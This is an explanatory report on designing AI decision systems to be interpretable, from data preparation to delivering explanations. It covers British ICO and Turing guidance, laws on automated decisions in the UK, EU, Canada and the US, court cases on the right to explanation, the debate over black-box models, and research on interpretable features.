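# Building interpretability into AI systems from data collection to the delivery of explanations

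## What does it mean to build interpretability into an AI pipeline?

An AI pipeline is the series of steps in which people collect data, prepare it, fit a model to it, and pass the model's results to whoever has to act on them. Building interpretability into the pipeline means designing each step so that a person can later follow how a result came about. This matters most where the results concern individuals, as in credit, health care and social services.

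A refused loan shows the difference. Suppose a lender scores applicants with a points table. An applicant earns points for a steady income and for years at one address, loses 15 points for each missed payment in the past two years, and needs 60 points to pass. Someone who scores 45 with three missed payments can see from the table that those payments caused the refusal, because the score would have been 90 without them. Now suppose the lender instead combines the outputs of a thousand decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. This model also refuses the loan, but nobody can follow the whole calculation in their head. To give a reason, the lender runs a second program that changes the applicant's details many times, records how the score changes, and estimates which details mattered. The estimate may be good, but it comes from a different calculation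 than the one that led to the refusal.

### Terms

The number of missed payments is a *feature*, an input variable that a model uses. During *training*, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the known outcomes of past cases, such as whether earlier borrowers repaid. The points in a points table can come from training, just as the thousand trees do, so the contrast above is not between hand-written rules and machine learning.

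An *interpretable model* is one whose calculation a person can follow, so the calculation itself serves as the explanation. *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), gives decision trees and linear regression (a weighted sum of the features) as examples. A small decision tree is easy to read, but a model that combines a thousand trees is not. A *black-box model* is one that is too complex for a person to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Even the points table is a black box to the applicant if the lender will not show it.

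A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a black-box model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training, like the second program's estimate. A *local* explanation covers one result, such as this applicant's refusal, while a *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. The full points table is a global explanation, and one applicant's sum is a local one.

*Faithfulness*, sometimes called fidelity, is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. An interpretable model's explanation is faithful by default because it is the computation itself, though a careless summary can make it inaccurate. Someone has to check whether a post-hoc explanation is faithful, and finding it plausible is not enough. For example, a loan officer may find "too many missed payments" a sensible reason even when the trees gave most weight to the applicant's postcode.

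Authors disagree on how to use "interpretable" and "explainable". Ramachandram and colleagues at the Vector Institute use interpretability for how a model functions internally and explainability for why it made a particular decision. The Alan Turing Institute's online guide *Transparency and Explainability* defines interpretability as the ability to know how and why a model performed as it did in a specific context, which includes most of what Ramachandram and colleagues call explainability. Software engineers sometimes use "explainable" for an entire system, including the office procedures around the model. From here on, this report uses "interpretable" only for a model that a person can follow directly, and "explanation" for any account of a result, whatever its origin. It uses "explainable" only in other people's titles and when describing their arguments.

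### The British guidance of 2019 and 2020

The practice of working on interpretability at every stage of an AI pipeline owes much to two British documents. The first came out in June 2019, when the UK government issued guidance on using AI in the public sector. The Alan Turing Institute's public policy programme contributed the part on ethics and safety, according to the University of Southampton's *Using AI in the public sector* (2019). That part, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), is a guide to designing and implementing AI systems responsibly.

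David Leslie then co-wrote a longer work on explanation alone, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, from The Alan Turing Institute and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), at that time the UK's data protection regulator. In October 2017, Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti's independent review of the British AI industry had recommended that the two organisations develop a framework for explaining AI decisions, and the government gave them the job in its AI Sector Deal of April 2018, as the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* recounts. They published a consultation draft in December 2019 and the final guidance in May 2020. The guidance has three parts, for compliance staff, technical teams and senior managers.

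The consultation draft of *Explaining decisions made with AI* (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, 2019) defines an "AI decision" broadly. It can be based on a prediction, a recommendation or a classification, whether or not a person is involved between the model's output and the outcome. Much of the draft follows from its stated principle that where people would expect an explanation from a human decision-maker, they should expect one from those accountable for an AI system.

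For technical teams the guidance breaks the work into six tasks, which the ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake* sets out:

1. Choose which types of explanation to put first, considering the field, the use and the effect on the individual, and record the reasons for the choice.
2. Collect and prepare the data with the eventual explanation in mind.
3. Build the system so that staff can extract the information the explanations need, using a model whose interpretability suits the use and its impact.
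4. Translate the model's statistical results into reasons that people without technical training can understand.
5. Train the implementers, the members of staff who use a model's output to make or communicate a decision, in the system's limits as well as its use.
6. Decide how to build and present the explanation to the decision recipient, the person about whom the organisation decides.

The ICO numbers the tasks but allows some to run at the same time or in cycles, and organisations may draw up their own plan. The Turing's online guide condenses the technical work into four stages: data collection and preprocessing, model selection, explanation extraction and explanation delivery. Five years after the guidance, Ramachandram and colleagues extend the work past delivery to include monitoring and maintenance.

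The six tasks allow black-box models. Under the third task, an organisation that uses one must make sure that its supplementary explanation techniques represent the system's behaviour reliably and accurately. This faithfulness can be hard to achieve. Interpretable models are therefore only one way to follow the guidance.

### Six types of explanation

The first task requires a list of explanation types to choose from, and the ICO and the Turing distinguish six. The Turing's online guide describes two sides to them: *process-based* explanations, which show that the people behind a system followed good practice in designing and running it, and *outcome-based* explanations, which clarify a particular result.

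| Type | About the process | About the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rationale | How the team set up data, model and explanation tools so that reasons would be available | Why the system gave this result for this person, in everyday language |
| Responsibility | Who answers for each stage of design and use | Whom to contact for a human review, and what happens next |
| Data | Where the training and test data came from, and how the team checked their quality | Which data about this person went into the decision |
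| Fairness | What the team did to reduce bias, and what its tests found | How others similar to this person fared |
| Safety and performance | How the team measures accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | How uncertain the result is, and whether the system ran reliably |
| Impact | How the team considered effects on individuals and society | What the decision means for this person |

The division between process and outcome is not exact. The Alan Turing Institute concedes that a responsibility explanation is, strictly speaking, entirely about process, but it puts the details of human review under outcome because people need them after a decision. An impact explanation often helps most before the decision, when the person can still take it into account.

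The ICO advises organisations to prioritise rationale and responsibility explanations in most cases. They should keep the other types available, since some recipients will want different information from the majority. The ICO also lets organisations add types or drop those that do not fit.

Only the rationale explanation depends heavily on the kind of model. A lender can name the manager in charge, list the records it consulted and publish its error rates without anybody understanding how the thousand trees combine. The fairness explanation depends partly on the model. A team can compare refusal rates between groups from the outputs alone, but the Turing also asks designers to watch for hidden proxies, features that stand in for a characteristic such as ethnicity. These are easier to notice in a model that somebody can read. An organisation could therefore give a good deal of honest explanation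 and still be unable to tell applicants why it made its decision, which is what most of them ask first.

### Legal status

The guidance has never been legally binding. In Part 1, the ICO describes it as good practice and states that it is not a statutory code. The legal obligations come from data protection law, which has changed since the ICO and the Turing drafted the guidance. At that time, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. For decisions with meaningful human involvement, the ICO and the Turing relied on the GDPR's general principles of fairness, transparency and accountability.

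The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then rewrote the British rules on automated decisions. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, changing a general prohibition with narrow exceptions into a more permissive regime built on safeguards. The law firm Arnold & Porter writes in its briefing *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) that people affected by an automated decision keep the right to know about it, to obtain meaningful human review and to challenge the outcome.

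The ICO placed the explanation guidance under review because of the Act, but does not appear to have issued a revised edition. A call for evidence on AI agents, which the regulator opened on 8 October 2026, still lists the guidance among the work it builds on (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). A new body, the Information Commission, had taken over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, with the same powers (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*).

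Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, which will carry more force than the 2020 text. Arnold & Porter expect the code in 2027 and note that courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming in mid-November 2026. Until it arrives, the 2020 text remains usable as a working method because its six tasks do not depend on the wording of Article 22, but its account of the law needs checking against the new articles.

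### Explainability-by-Design

An organisation that knows it owes its applicants a rationale and a data explanation still has to write programs that produce them, and the guidance does not specify how. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) offer a general method in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*. They model it on Privacy by Design, the principle that engineers should build data protection into a system from the start. They likewise want explanation to be proactive, so that nobody has to reconstruct a decision forensically after a complaint. They also want it to be on by default, embedded in the design, present through the whole life of the data, open to audit, and centred on the user.

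The method has three phases. Domain experts, such as lawyers, managers or sociologists, first list every explanation that regulations or business needs call for. Data engineers then build a service that generates those explanations. Finally, stakeholders judge whether the results meet the original requirements.

The engineering phase relies on *provenance*, a structured record of the people, organisations and data that contributed to a decision and of how each piece of data derives from others. The service turns the application's logs into a provenance trace, searches the trace for the facts an explanation needs, and inserts them into sentences planned in advance. Huynh and colleagues chose this older technique over generative AI because legally required explanations must be precise and not misleading, and generative systems sometimes produce false statements.

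They tried the engineering phase on two cases developed with a credit rating agency and a local education authority. In one, a bank rejects a credit card application within seconds, using a report from a credit reference agency. In the other, an education authority allocates school places by matching parents' preferences against each school's ranking criteria, and disappointed parents telephone to ask why. A letter tailored to each child should prevent some of those calls. The engineering took as little as two hours per sentence of explanation, not counting the time needed to find out which explanations people need and to test the results on them.

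The two cases also differ in how much a trace can explain. School criteria are explicit rules, so a record of which rule applied to which child can fully explain a decision. In the bank's case, the trace can show which agency supplied the report and which records it contained, but if a black-box model turned those records into a score, the trace can't show how. Huynh and colleagues focus on explaining the process around such a model because, they argue, a layperson learns little from being told which data point changed a prediction. That argument is reasonable, and their method would catch errors that studying the model could not reveal, such as a report about the wrong person. But it complements an interpretable model and cannot replace one.

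### Why the stages depend on each other

The points table from the opening can become hard to interpret at either end of the pipeline. Suppose the lender buys a new feature, a "stability index" between 0 and 1 that a data supplier computes from two hundred measurements of a person's bank transactions. The table now takes off 30 points for any index below 0.4, and an applicant with 0.37 fails. The model is still simple and anyone can check the sum, but the reason for the refusal is "your stability index is 0.37", which neither the applicant nor the loan officer can connect with anything the applicant did. Choosing a simple model doesn't fix this, because the information was lost earlier, when the supplier combined two hundred measurements into one number.

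If the lender drops the index and uses only features with a plain meaning, the refusal letter might read "revolving utilisation 0.91, minus 20 points". This is completely faithful, but an applicant who does not know that the figure compares card debt with card limits cannot see that paying down the cards would help, or notice that the lender has one of the limits wrong. The letter does not yet contain an explanation as Huynh and colleagues define it, which is a statement that enables its recipient to understand a decision better and, where necessary, to take action, for instance by contesting it.

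## How interpretable must a system be for the decision it makes?

A team needs to decide how interpretable a system must be before it chooses a model, because the answer rules some models out. A parcel-sorting program that misreads one postcode in a thousand needs thorough testing but hardly any explanation, since staff can sort the parcel again. A loan model needs more explanation, because applicants may act on the reasons or dispute them. Most systems fall between these two, and placing them takes judgement. In many countries the law also sets a minimum.

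### Factors in the British guidance

In the third of its six tasks, the ICO has teams consider the domain and the impact before anything technical. High impact alone does not determine which kind of assurance people need, because standards differ between domains. In financial services, lenders face strict expectations about justifying credit decisions, so they largely need a fully transparent system. Medicine has strict safety standards, so hospitals mainly have to show through extensive testing and validation that a tool works.

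To illustrate impact, the ICO compares pairs of systems built on similar techniques. A computer vision program may sort employees' handwritten feedback forms or safety risks at a security checkpoint. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, may triage applicants at a licensing agency or sick patients in an accident and emergency department. The systems in each pair could use the same model and differ only in the consequences of an error. The second pair is less clear-cut, because a taxi driver whose application goes to the back of the queue may lose weeks of income.

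The ICO sees less need to invest in a highly interpretable system when the stakes are low, the system does not directly affect people's lives, and it processes no potentially sensitive social or demographic data. The feedback sorter would no longer fit that description if managers began using its output to assess the employees who wrote the forms. Because the grade applies to a particular use, a team has to grade the system again when its use changes.

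How interpretable a system must be also depends on the kind of data it uses. *Social data* describe people's demographic characteristics, behaviour or culture, and *biophysical data* are biological or physical measurements. Social data carry a risk of discrimination, so the ICO advises teams to put interpretability first and avoid black boxes. More complex systems may suit biophysical data when the purpose is scientific insight, as in predicting protein structures, or practical operation, as in steering a vehicle by camera. If such a system is also high-impact or safety-critical, teams should give heavy weight to its safety and performance when deciding whether to use it. A system that uses both kinds of data and directly affects individuals has to address both the risk of discrimination and the need for safety and performance.

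This division is only approximate. The ICO itself warns that biophysical data can carry bias, such as when the people in a dataset do not represent the people the system will serve. Medical records also contain both kinds of data, such as blood pressure readings, which are biophysical, and counts of missed appointments, which are behavioural and may reflect a patient's working hours more than their health.

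Data can also be conventional, such as payment history or length of employment, or unconventional, such as readings from a phone's gyroscope or battery monitor, or text from social media. The ICO treats unconventional data about individuals the same way as social data and wants the models that use it to be transparent. It also wants the team to record what attribute each unconventional input represents and how that attribute could be used in evidence-based reasoning. For example, a lender that uses GPS locations in a credit model must be able to write down what a location is supposed to indicate about the borrower. If it can't, it has a good reason to drop the feature.

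Once a team has graded the need for interpretability, the ICO's default is an interpretable model wherever one is possible and suits the application. The ICO accepts that the most effective systems for classifying images, recognising speech or detecting anomalies in video are likely to be opaque. A team that chooses a black box should have considered the risks in advance, have the staff and resources to run it responsibly, and have explanation tools that give recipients meaningful information. The guidance doesn't assign points to these factors or provide a formula for combining them. Two careful teams could grade the same system differently, so a written record of their reasons is important.

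### Reversibility, appeal and the human decision-maker

If an organisation can quickly undo a wrong decision, an explanation that arrives afterwards is still useful. For example, an applicant wrongly refused a payment can complain, have the error found, and receive the money a week late. When a decision cannot be undone, a later explanation cannot repair the harm, so someone, usually the implementer, has to understand the reasons before the decision takes effect. Reversibility therefore affects who needs the explanation and when, as well as how thorough it must be.

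People can hardly say what is wrong with a decision if they do not know the reasons for it, so a system usually needs to be interpretable even when they have a right of appeal. An appeal replaces an explanation only when the reviewer decides the case again from the evidence, without relying on the model's score. Few organisations that bought a model to save staff time will want to review many decisions this way.

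A system needs to be more interpretable when people are supposed to correct it than when it runs fully automatically. A loan officer who sees a score of 0.81 and no reasons can accept or ignore it, but cannot tell when it rests on a mistake. Much of the law, however, imposes stronger duties to explain when no human takes part.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government requires its departments to use a graded scheme. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or assist administrative decisions, so it still applies when an official signs off the result. Before a system goes live, the department must complete an impact assessment and publish the outcome. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts the department's answers into a percentage score, which places the system on one of four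 levels. The level depends partly on how long the effects last, whether they are reversible and how risky the data are. Carrying out the measures that a level requires does not lower the level.

| Level | Likely impact | Typical effects | Who may decide | Approval before launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system alone | None |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | The system alone | None |
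| III | High | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

The directive requires more explanation for systems with a greater impact. For the lowest-impact systems, the department must publish a plain-language explanation of the system's common results on its website. For the highest-impact systems, it must also give an individual explanation with every decision that denies somebody a benefit or service, or that involves regulatory action. In both cases, it must tell people how to seek recourse where appropriate. The directive also requires outside expert review of all but the lowest-impact systems, and training that enables staff to review, explain and oversee them.

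These requirements follow the directive's wording before November 2024. That month, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set out new wording that would require departments to approve the assessment as well as complete and publish it.

No level prohibits any particular kind of model. A department can use a black box at Level IV if it can explain each refusal, pass the expert review and win the Treasury Board's approval. Opaque models become harder to justify as the stakes rise, but the department chooses whether to use one.

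### Laws that apply above a threshold

Most other laws on explanation use a threshold rather than a scale like Canada's. The GDPR's duty to explain, for example, covers only decisions that both rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application.

In *SCHUFA Holding*, a German case decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on the score. Before the ruling, a credit agency could argue that the decision was not "solely" automated because the agency only calculated the score and the lender made the decision.

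In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps a threshold for the safeguards on automated decisions. Under the amended UK GDPR's section on *Automated individual decision-making*, they apply to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The law firm Burges Salmon expects disputes over what counts as meaningful. Under earlier ICO guidance, human involvement should come after the automated decision and relate to the actual outcome, but many large systems, including some for credit scoring, use automated triage and pass only part of the work to people. If a lender's model approves the strongest applications, refuses the weakest and sends the rest to staff, the safeguards could apply to some applicants and not others.

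The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused credit applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal, whether a computer or a bank manager made the decision. Under Regulation B, a lender may not simply answer that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the rule, stated in a 2022 circular that lenders using complex algorithms are not exempt. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it does not depend on the circular. In November 2025 the bureau proposed to cut back other parts of Regulation B, chiefly liability for policies that are neutral on their face but harm some groups more than others, but it did not propose to remove the duty to give reasons.

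California's new privacy rules extend beyond credit. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* (2025), they give consumers access to meaningful information about the logic, inputs and outputs of technology that makes significant decisions about them. Businesses must also offer an appeal with human review and, for certain processes, a way to opt out.

The EU's AI Act adds two duties. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for *deployers*, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people whom a decision significantly and adversely affects the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). This right covers most high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which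 includes credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits.

Because Article 86 lacks the word "solely", it covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output, which the GDPR often does not cover. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will probably be used mainly in cases with a human decision-maker.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including Article 13, partly because technical standards were missing. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.

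The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the provision that classifies the Annex III uses as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can successfully invoke Article 86 before then. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only once its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

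### The ten-euro telephone contract

A mobile phone operator refused to let a woman, known in court as CK, take out or extend a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. In her case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union gave the fullest judicial account so far of what the GDPR's right to an explanation includes.

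CK first went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, claiming that trade secrecy meant it did not have to reveal anything more. It had already told CK a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information was not enough for CK to understand how the score had come about. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, declined to act because it thought the agency had done enough, although the agency had supplied nothing since the ruling. CK then took the city to court.

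The Viennese court had to decide exactly what the agency owed, and it appointed an expert. The expert wanted CK to receive:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data earned the same value.

To let her check all this, the agency was also to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had reason to be suspicious, because the score the agency had sent CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to pay 10 euros a month. The agency had apparently explained a different calculation from the one used to refuse her the contract.

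The European court held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision mechanism works and of its result. The company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. This amounts to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. If the agency had used one calculation for the operator and described another to CK, it had to explain how the calculation used for the operator had produced its result.

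Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court tied the right to its purpose, which is to help people understand the reasons for a decision so that they can express a view on it or contest it. A formula does not help most people do so. A company still has this duty when its system is complicated.

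The court suggested that it could be enough, for example, to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. The lender with the points table could tell the applicant that they would have scored 60 and passed with two missed payments instead of three. A lender with a black box can also find such a statement by rerunning the model with altered data. The judgment therefore does not rule out black boxes, provided that what the company tells people is true of the model it used.

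A company that considers the information a trade secret must still hand it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and may order full or partial disclosure. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The court found this incompatible with the GDPR because a national legislature cannot decide in advance how those interests balance.

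The judges mention the 10 euros only when they recount the facts, and nothing in their reasoning reduces the duty to explain because the contract was cheap. They took it as given that CK's refusal was an automated decision with significant effects, and did not decide that every minor refusal is one. Once a decision meets that threshold, the GDPR grants the same right to an explanation for a phone contract as for a mortgage.

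The contract's monthly charge was a poor measure of the stakes. A credit agency serves many companies, so someone refused a phone contract today because of a faulty assessment could be refused a loan next month. Based on its factors, the ICO would also have recommended an interpretable model whatever the charge, because date of birth, address and sex are social data.

The judgment sets out what a company must be able to explain, but not when it should prepare to do so. *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) connects it with Article 25 of the GDPR, which obliges organisations to build data protection into their systems. On that reading, an organisation would need to plan for explanations during design. Regulators are still working out the practical details. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance would require two forms of explanation, according to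 *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The consultation ended on 26 May 2026.

### Do high stakes require an interpretable model?

None of these laws prohibits black boxes. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that this is too lenient. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the black box in every case, because it would then be an equivalent model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model in nine cases out of ten, it is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

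Rudin also considers the people who use the output. A judge who receives a risk score from a secret formula cannot tell whether it already accounts for the seriousness of the current charge, and so does not know whether to weigh the charge separately. Clerks make typing errors when they enter a defendant's history, and these are hard to notice if nobody can retrace the calculation.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule is milder than her paper's title because it would not forbid a black box that was clearly more accurate. She believes that an equally accurate interpretable model usually exists where the data consist of meaningful features, a claim that depends on measured differences in accuracy between the two kinds of model.

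The philosopher Alex John London considers that situation in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium treats bipolar disorder is still uncertain. They trusted these drugs because of evidence that they helped. Medical theories that explained everything have often turned out to be wrong and harmful. London concludes that careful testing of a system for a defined task can justify using it without knowing how it works, and that giving up accuracy for interpretability may harm patients' health. He adds that people easily mistake the associations in a readable model for causes.

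The best answer to London is that a test can share the model's flaw. In a well-known case from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015), records of pneumonia patients showed that those with asthma died less often, because hospitals had treated them more intensively. A model that learns this pattern predicts well on further records from the same hospitals, but using it to decide whom to send home would endanger patients with asthma. Researchers found the pattern because they could read one of their models. The accuracy figures did not reveal it.

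London's side can reply that the right test is a trial comparing patients whose doctors use the model with patients whose doctors do not. Such a trial would measure the harm directly, including harm from patterns that look harmless on inspection. I find this convincing for medicine, where such trials are established practice, but it helps much less where nobody can run one.

Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist, defends black boxes on more practical grounds in *In Defense of the Black Box* (2019). She finds them reasonable when the loss from a wrong answer is small compared with the value of a right one, when they give the best results available, and when they suggest ideas that researchers can then investigate. The first and third cases hardly conflict with Rudin, who is concerned with high-stakes decisions. The second does, and a lender and a refused applicant may disagree about which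 results are best.

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), the philosopher Scott Robbins argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on its context and possible harm, not on who or what makes it. A refusal of credit needs justifying whether a person or a program issued it, and many harmless uses of AI need no explanation at all. When a decision does need an explanation, Robbins argues, the explanation helps only if we already know which considerations are acceptable for that decision. But in that case we could program those considerations directly and would not need machine learning.

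The catch is less serious than it sounds, because people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A lender may be sure that missed payments are a fair consideration and ethnicity is not, and still need data to learn whether a missed payment should lower a score by 15 points or 5. People can choose the features, and an interpretable model can learn the points. Robbins could respond that the weights need justifying too, because a good statistical fit does not make a penalty fair. That is true, but people can debate whether a 15-point penalty is fair only if they can see it.

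Another reply to the defenders of accuracy comes from Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022), which grounds a right to explanation in people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their own interests within the institutions that govern them. People need to know the rules to plan around them and to object when an official applies them wrongly. A lender's accuracy across all applicants does not serve this interest, since one applicant's file may still contain someone else's debts.

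These arguments suit different decisions. London's argument works best where the patient and institution want the same result, the correct answer is known soon enough to check the system's output, and a trial is possible. Reading a scan for a fracture meets all three conditions. Robbins's argument suits decisions that should follow agreed criteria, such as allocating school places, for which ordinary rules may do better than any learned model.

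Rudin's argument is strongest for credit, public benefits and social services. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its accuracy figures come mainly from those it accepted. The problem is harder in child protection, because if social workers act on a high risk score and the child comes to no harm, the outcome looks the same whether they prevented the harm or the score was wrong. Tested accuracy can justify much less in such cases, and the people involved have strong reasons to contest the decision.

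## How do data collection and preparation decide what can be explained?

Child protection also has a well-documented case of a simple model that confused its users. In one Colorado county, social workers known as screeners decide which reports of suspected child abuse to investigate, usually after five to ten minutes on each. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of work with 19 screeners on how to use a risk score from 1 to 20. The score came from a LASSO regression, a weighted sum whose training method pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The model used 461 features, such as the ages of the child and parents and their past referrals, to predict whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

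Three teams of screeners tried the score alone on past cases and tended to disregard it when it contradicted their own judgement, even though researchers usually class a weighted sum like this one as interpretable. Zytek and colleagues then built a tool, also named Sibyl, that lists how much each feature raises or lowers the score. Thirteen screeners used it in 73 case analyses and called the list helpful in 92% of them. They called a page for trying out "what if" changes helpful in only 16%.

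Some of the features on the list were also odd. The list included all of the 400-plus inputs, many with almost no weight. The child's age appeared both as a number and as a series of yes-or-no age groups, so an age group could count heavily while the age itself did not. Some entries were statements marked true or false, which took effort to understand. One entry lowered the risk score because two parents had no recorded date of birth, "which I can't imagine is protective", a screener wrote.

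None of these problems came from the arithmetic, and the researchers fixed most of them without retraining the model. They showed ten features by default, merged the overlapping age entries and added up their contributions, and replaced "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings". The feature for missing birth dates was harder to fix, because no rewording could make it a sensible reason for a prediction.

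Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) later wrote in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the features, not the type of model or explanation. This is the researchers' overall judgement, not a count. Screeners in the 2021 study also said they distrusted scores because the model ignored certain facts or because the scores seemed wrong. That study used synthetic data and did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

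### Properties of an interpretable feature

Zytek and colleagues conclude from this case and four others that models are only as interpretable as their features. They distinguish the *model-ready feature space*, the form of the data that gives the best predictions, from the *interpretable feature space*, the form that helps people act. Developers mostly need the model-ready form, while decision-makers and the people affected usually need the interpretable one. The taxonomy describes what each form requires.

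| Property | What it requires | Example | Mainly serves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readable | Words or codes the reader knows | "Age", not "x12" | People |
| Human-worded | The phrasing users find most natural | "No siblings", not "siblings: false" | People |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity people can reason about | Humidity, not its logarithm | People |
| Meaningful | A believable connection with the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed | Both |
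| Abstract concept | An expert's combination of several measurements | "Participation" in an online course | Both |
| Trackable | A link back to the raw data | Average pulse, shown with the recording | Both |
| Simulatable | Enough detail to recompute the value | "Total miles per year", not "yearly miles" | Both |
| Predictive | A correlation with the outcome | Horsepower again | The model |
| Model-compatible | A format the model accepts | Numbers in place of colour names | The model |
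| Model-ready | The final form used in training | Standardised horsepower | The model |

A feature can have some of these properties and lack others. The missing birth dates were readable and understandable but not meaningful. The lender's "stability index" may be predictive, but it is neither understandable nor simulatable. The properties also depend on the reader, since "revolving utilisation" is natural wording for a credit analyst but jargon to most borrowers.

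The taxonomy is based on experience, and nobody has tested each property separately. There was little earlier work to draw on. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features. Only 30 defined the term even briefly, and only one measured a feature's interpretability with users.

Their health care project shows why trackability matters. Six clinicians were using a model that predicted complications after heart surgery. They found aggregate features, such as a patient's average pulse, harder to interpret than the original signal. An average of 80 could come from a steady pulse or one that swung between 50 and 110. The remedy was to show the original signal next to the feature.

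In a satellite project, six specialists examined unusual sensor readings that a model had flagged. The software had filled gaps in the data with estimates, and users were confused when the charts showed the estimates as if they were measurements. Explanations should therefore mark every value that was not measured.

### Common preparation steps

Routine data preparation causes much of the gap between the two forms. Some steps only change how the data look, so a team can reverse them exactly before showing an explanation, but other steps discard information.

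*One-hot encoding* turns a category into several yes-or-no columns, because many models accept only numbers. Suppose half of a lender's applicants own their home, 40% rent and 10% live with family. The model adds 8 points for owning, subtracts 4 for renting and adds nothing for living with family. In a weighted sum, a column's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. A renter's explanation therefore has two entries for the same fact, −4 for not owning (8 × (0 − 0.5)) and −2.4 for renting (−4 × (1 − 0.4)). Adding them gives "housing: renting, −6.4 points compared with the average applicant", which is correct and much easier to read.

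*Standardising* subtracts a feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of spread, so that features on different scales become comparable. In a forestry example from Zytek and colleagues, an elevation of 3,179 metres becomes 0.784. Their figures imply a standard deviation of about 280 metres and an average of about 2,960, so multiplying 0.784 by the first and adding the second recovers the elevation. This conversion doesn't change the elevation's contribution to the score, so the display can show metres.

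*Binning* groups numbers into ranges, and the original values cannot be recovered from the binned data alone. The choice of boundaries affects how easily readers can interpret the groups. Equal-width bins in the forestry data produce a class from 2,525 to 3,192 metres, which matches no real division of the land, whereas bins based on ecological zones include "foothills" and "subalpine". The screeners likewise found age groups useful when they followed stages of child development, such as infant, toddler and teenager.

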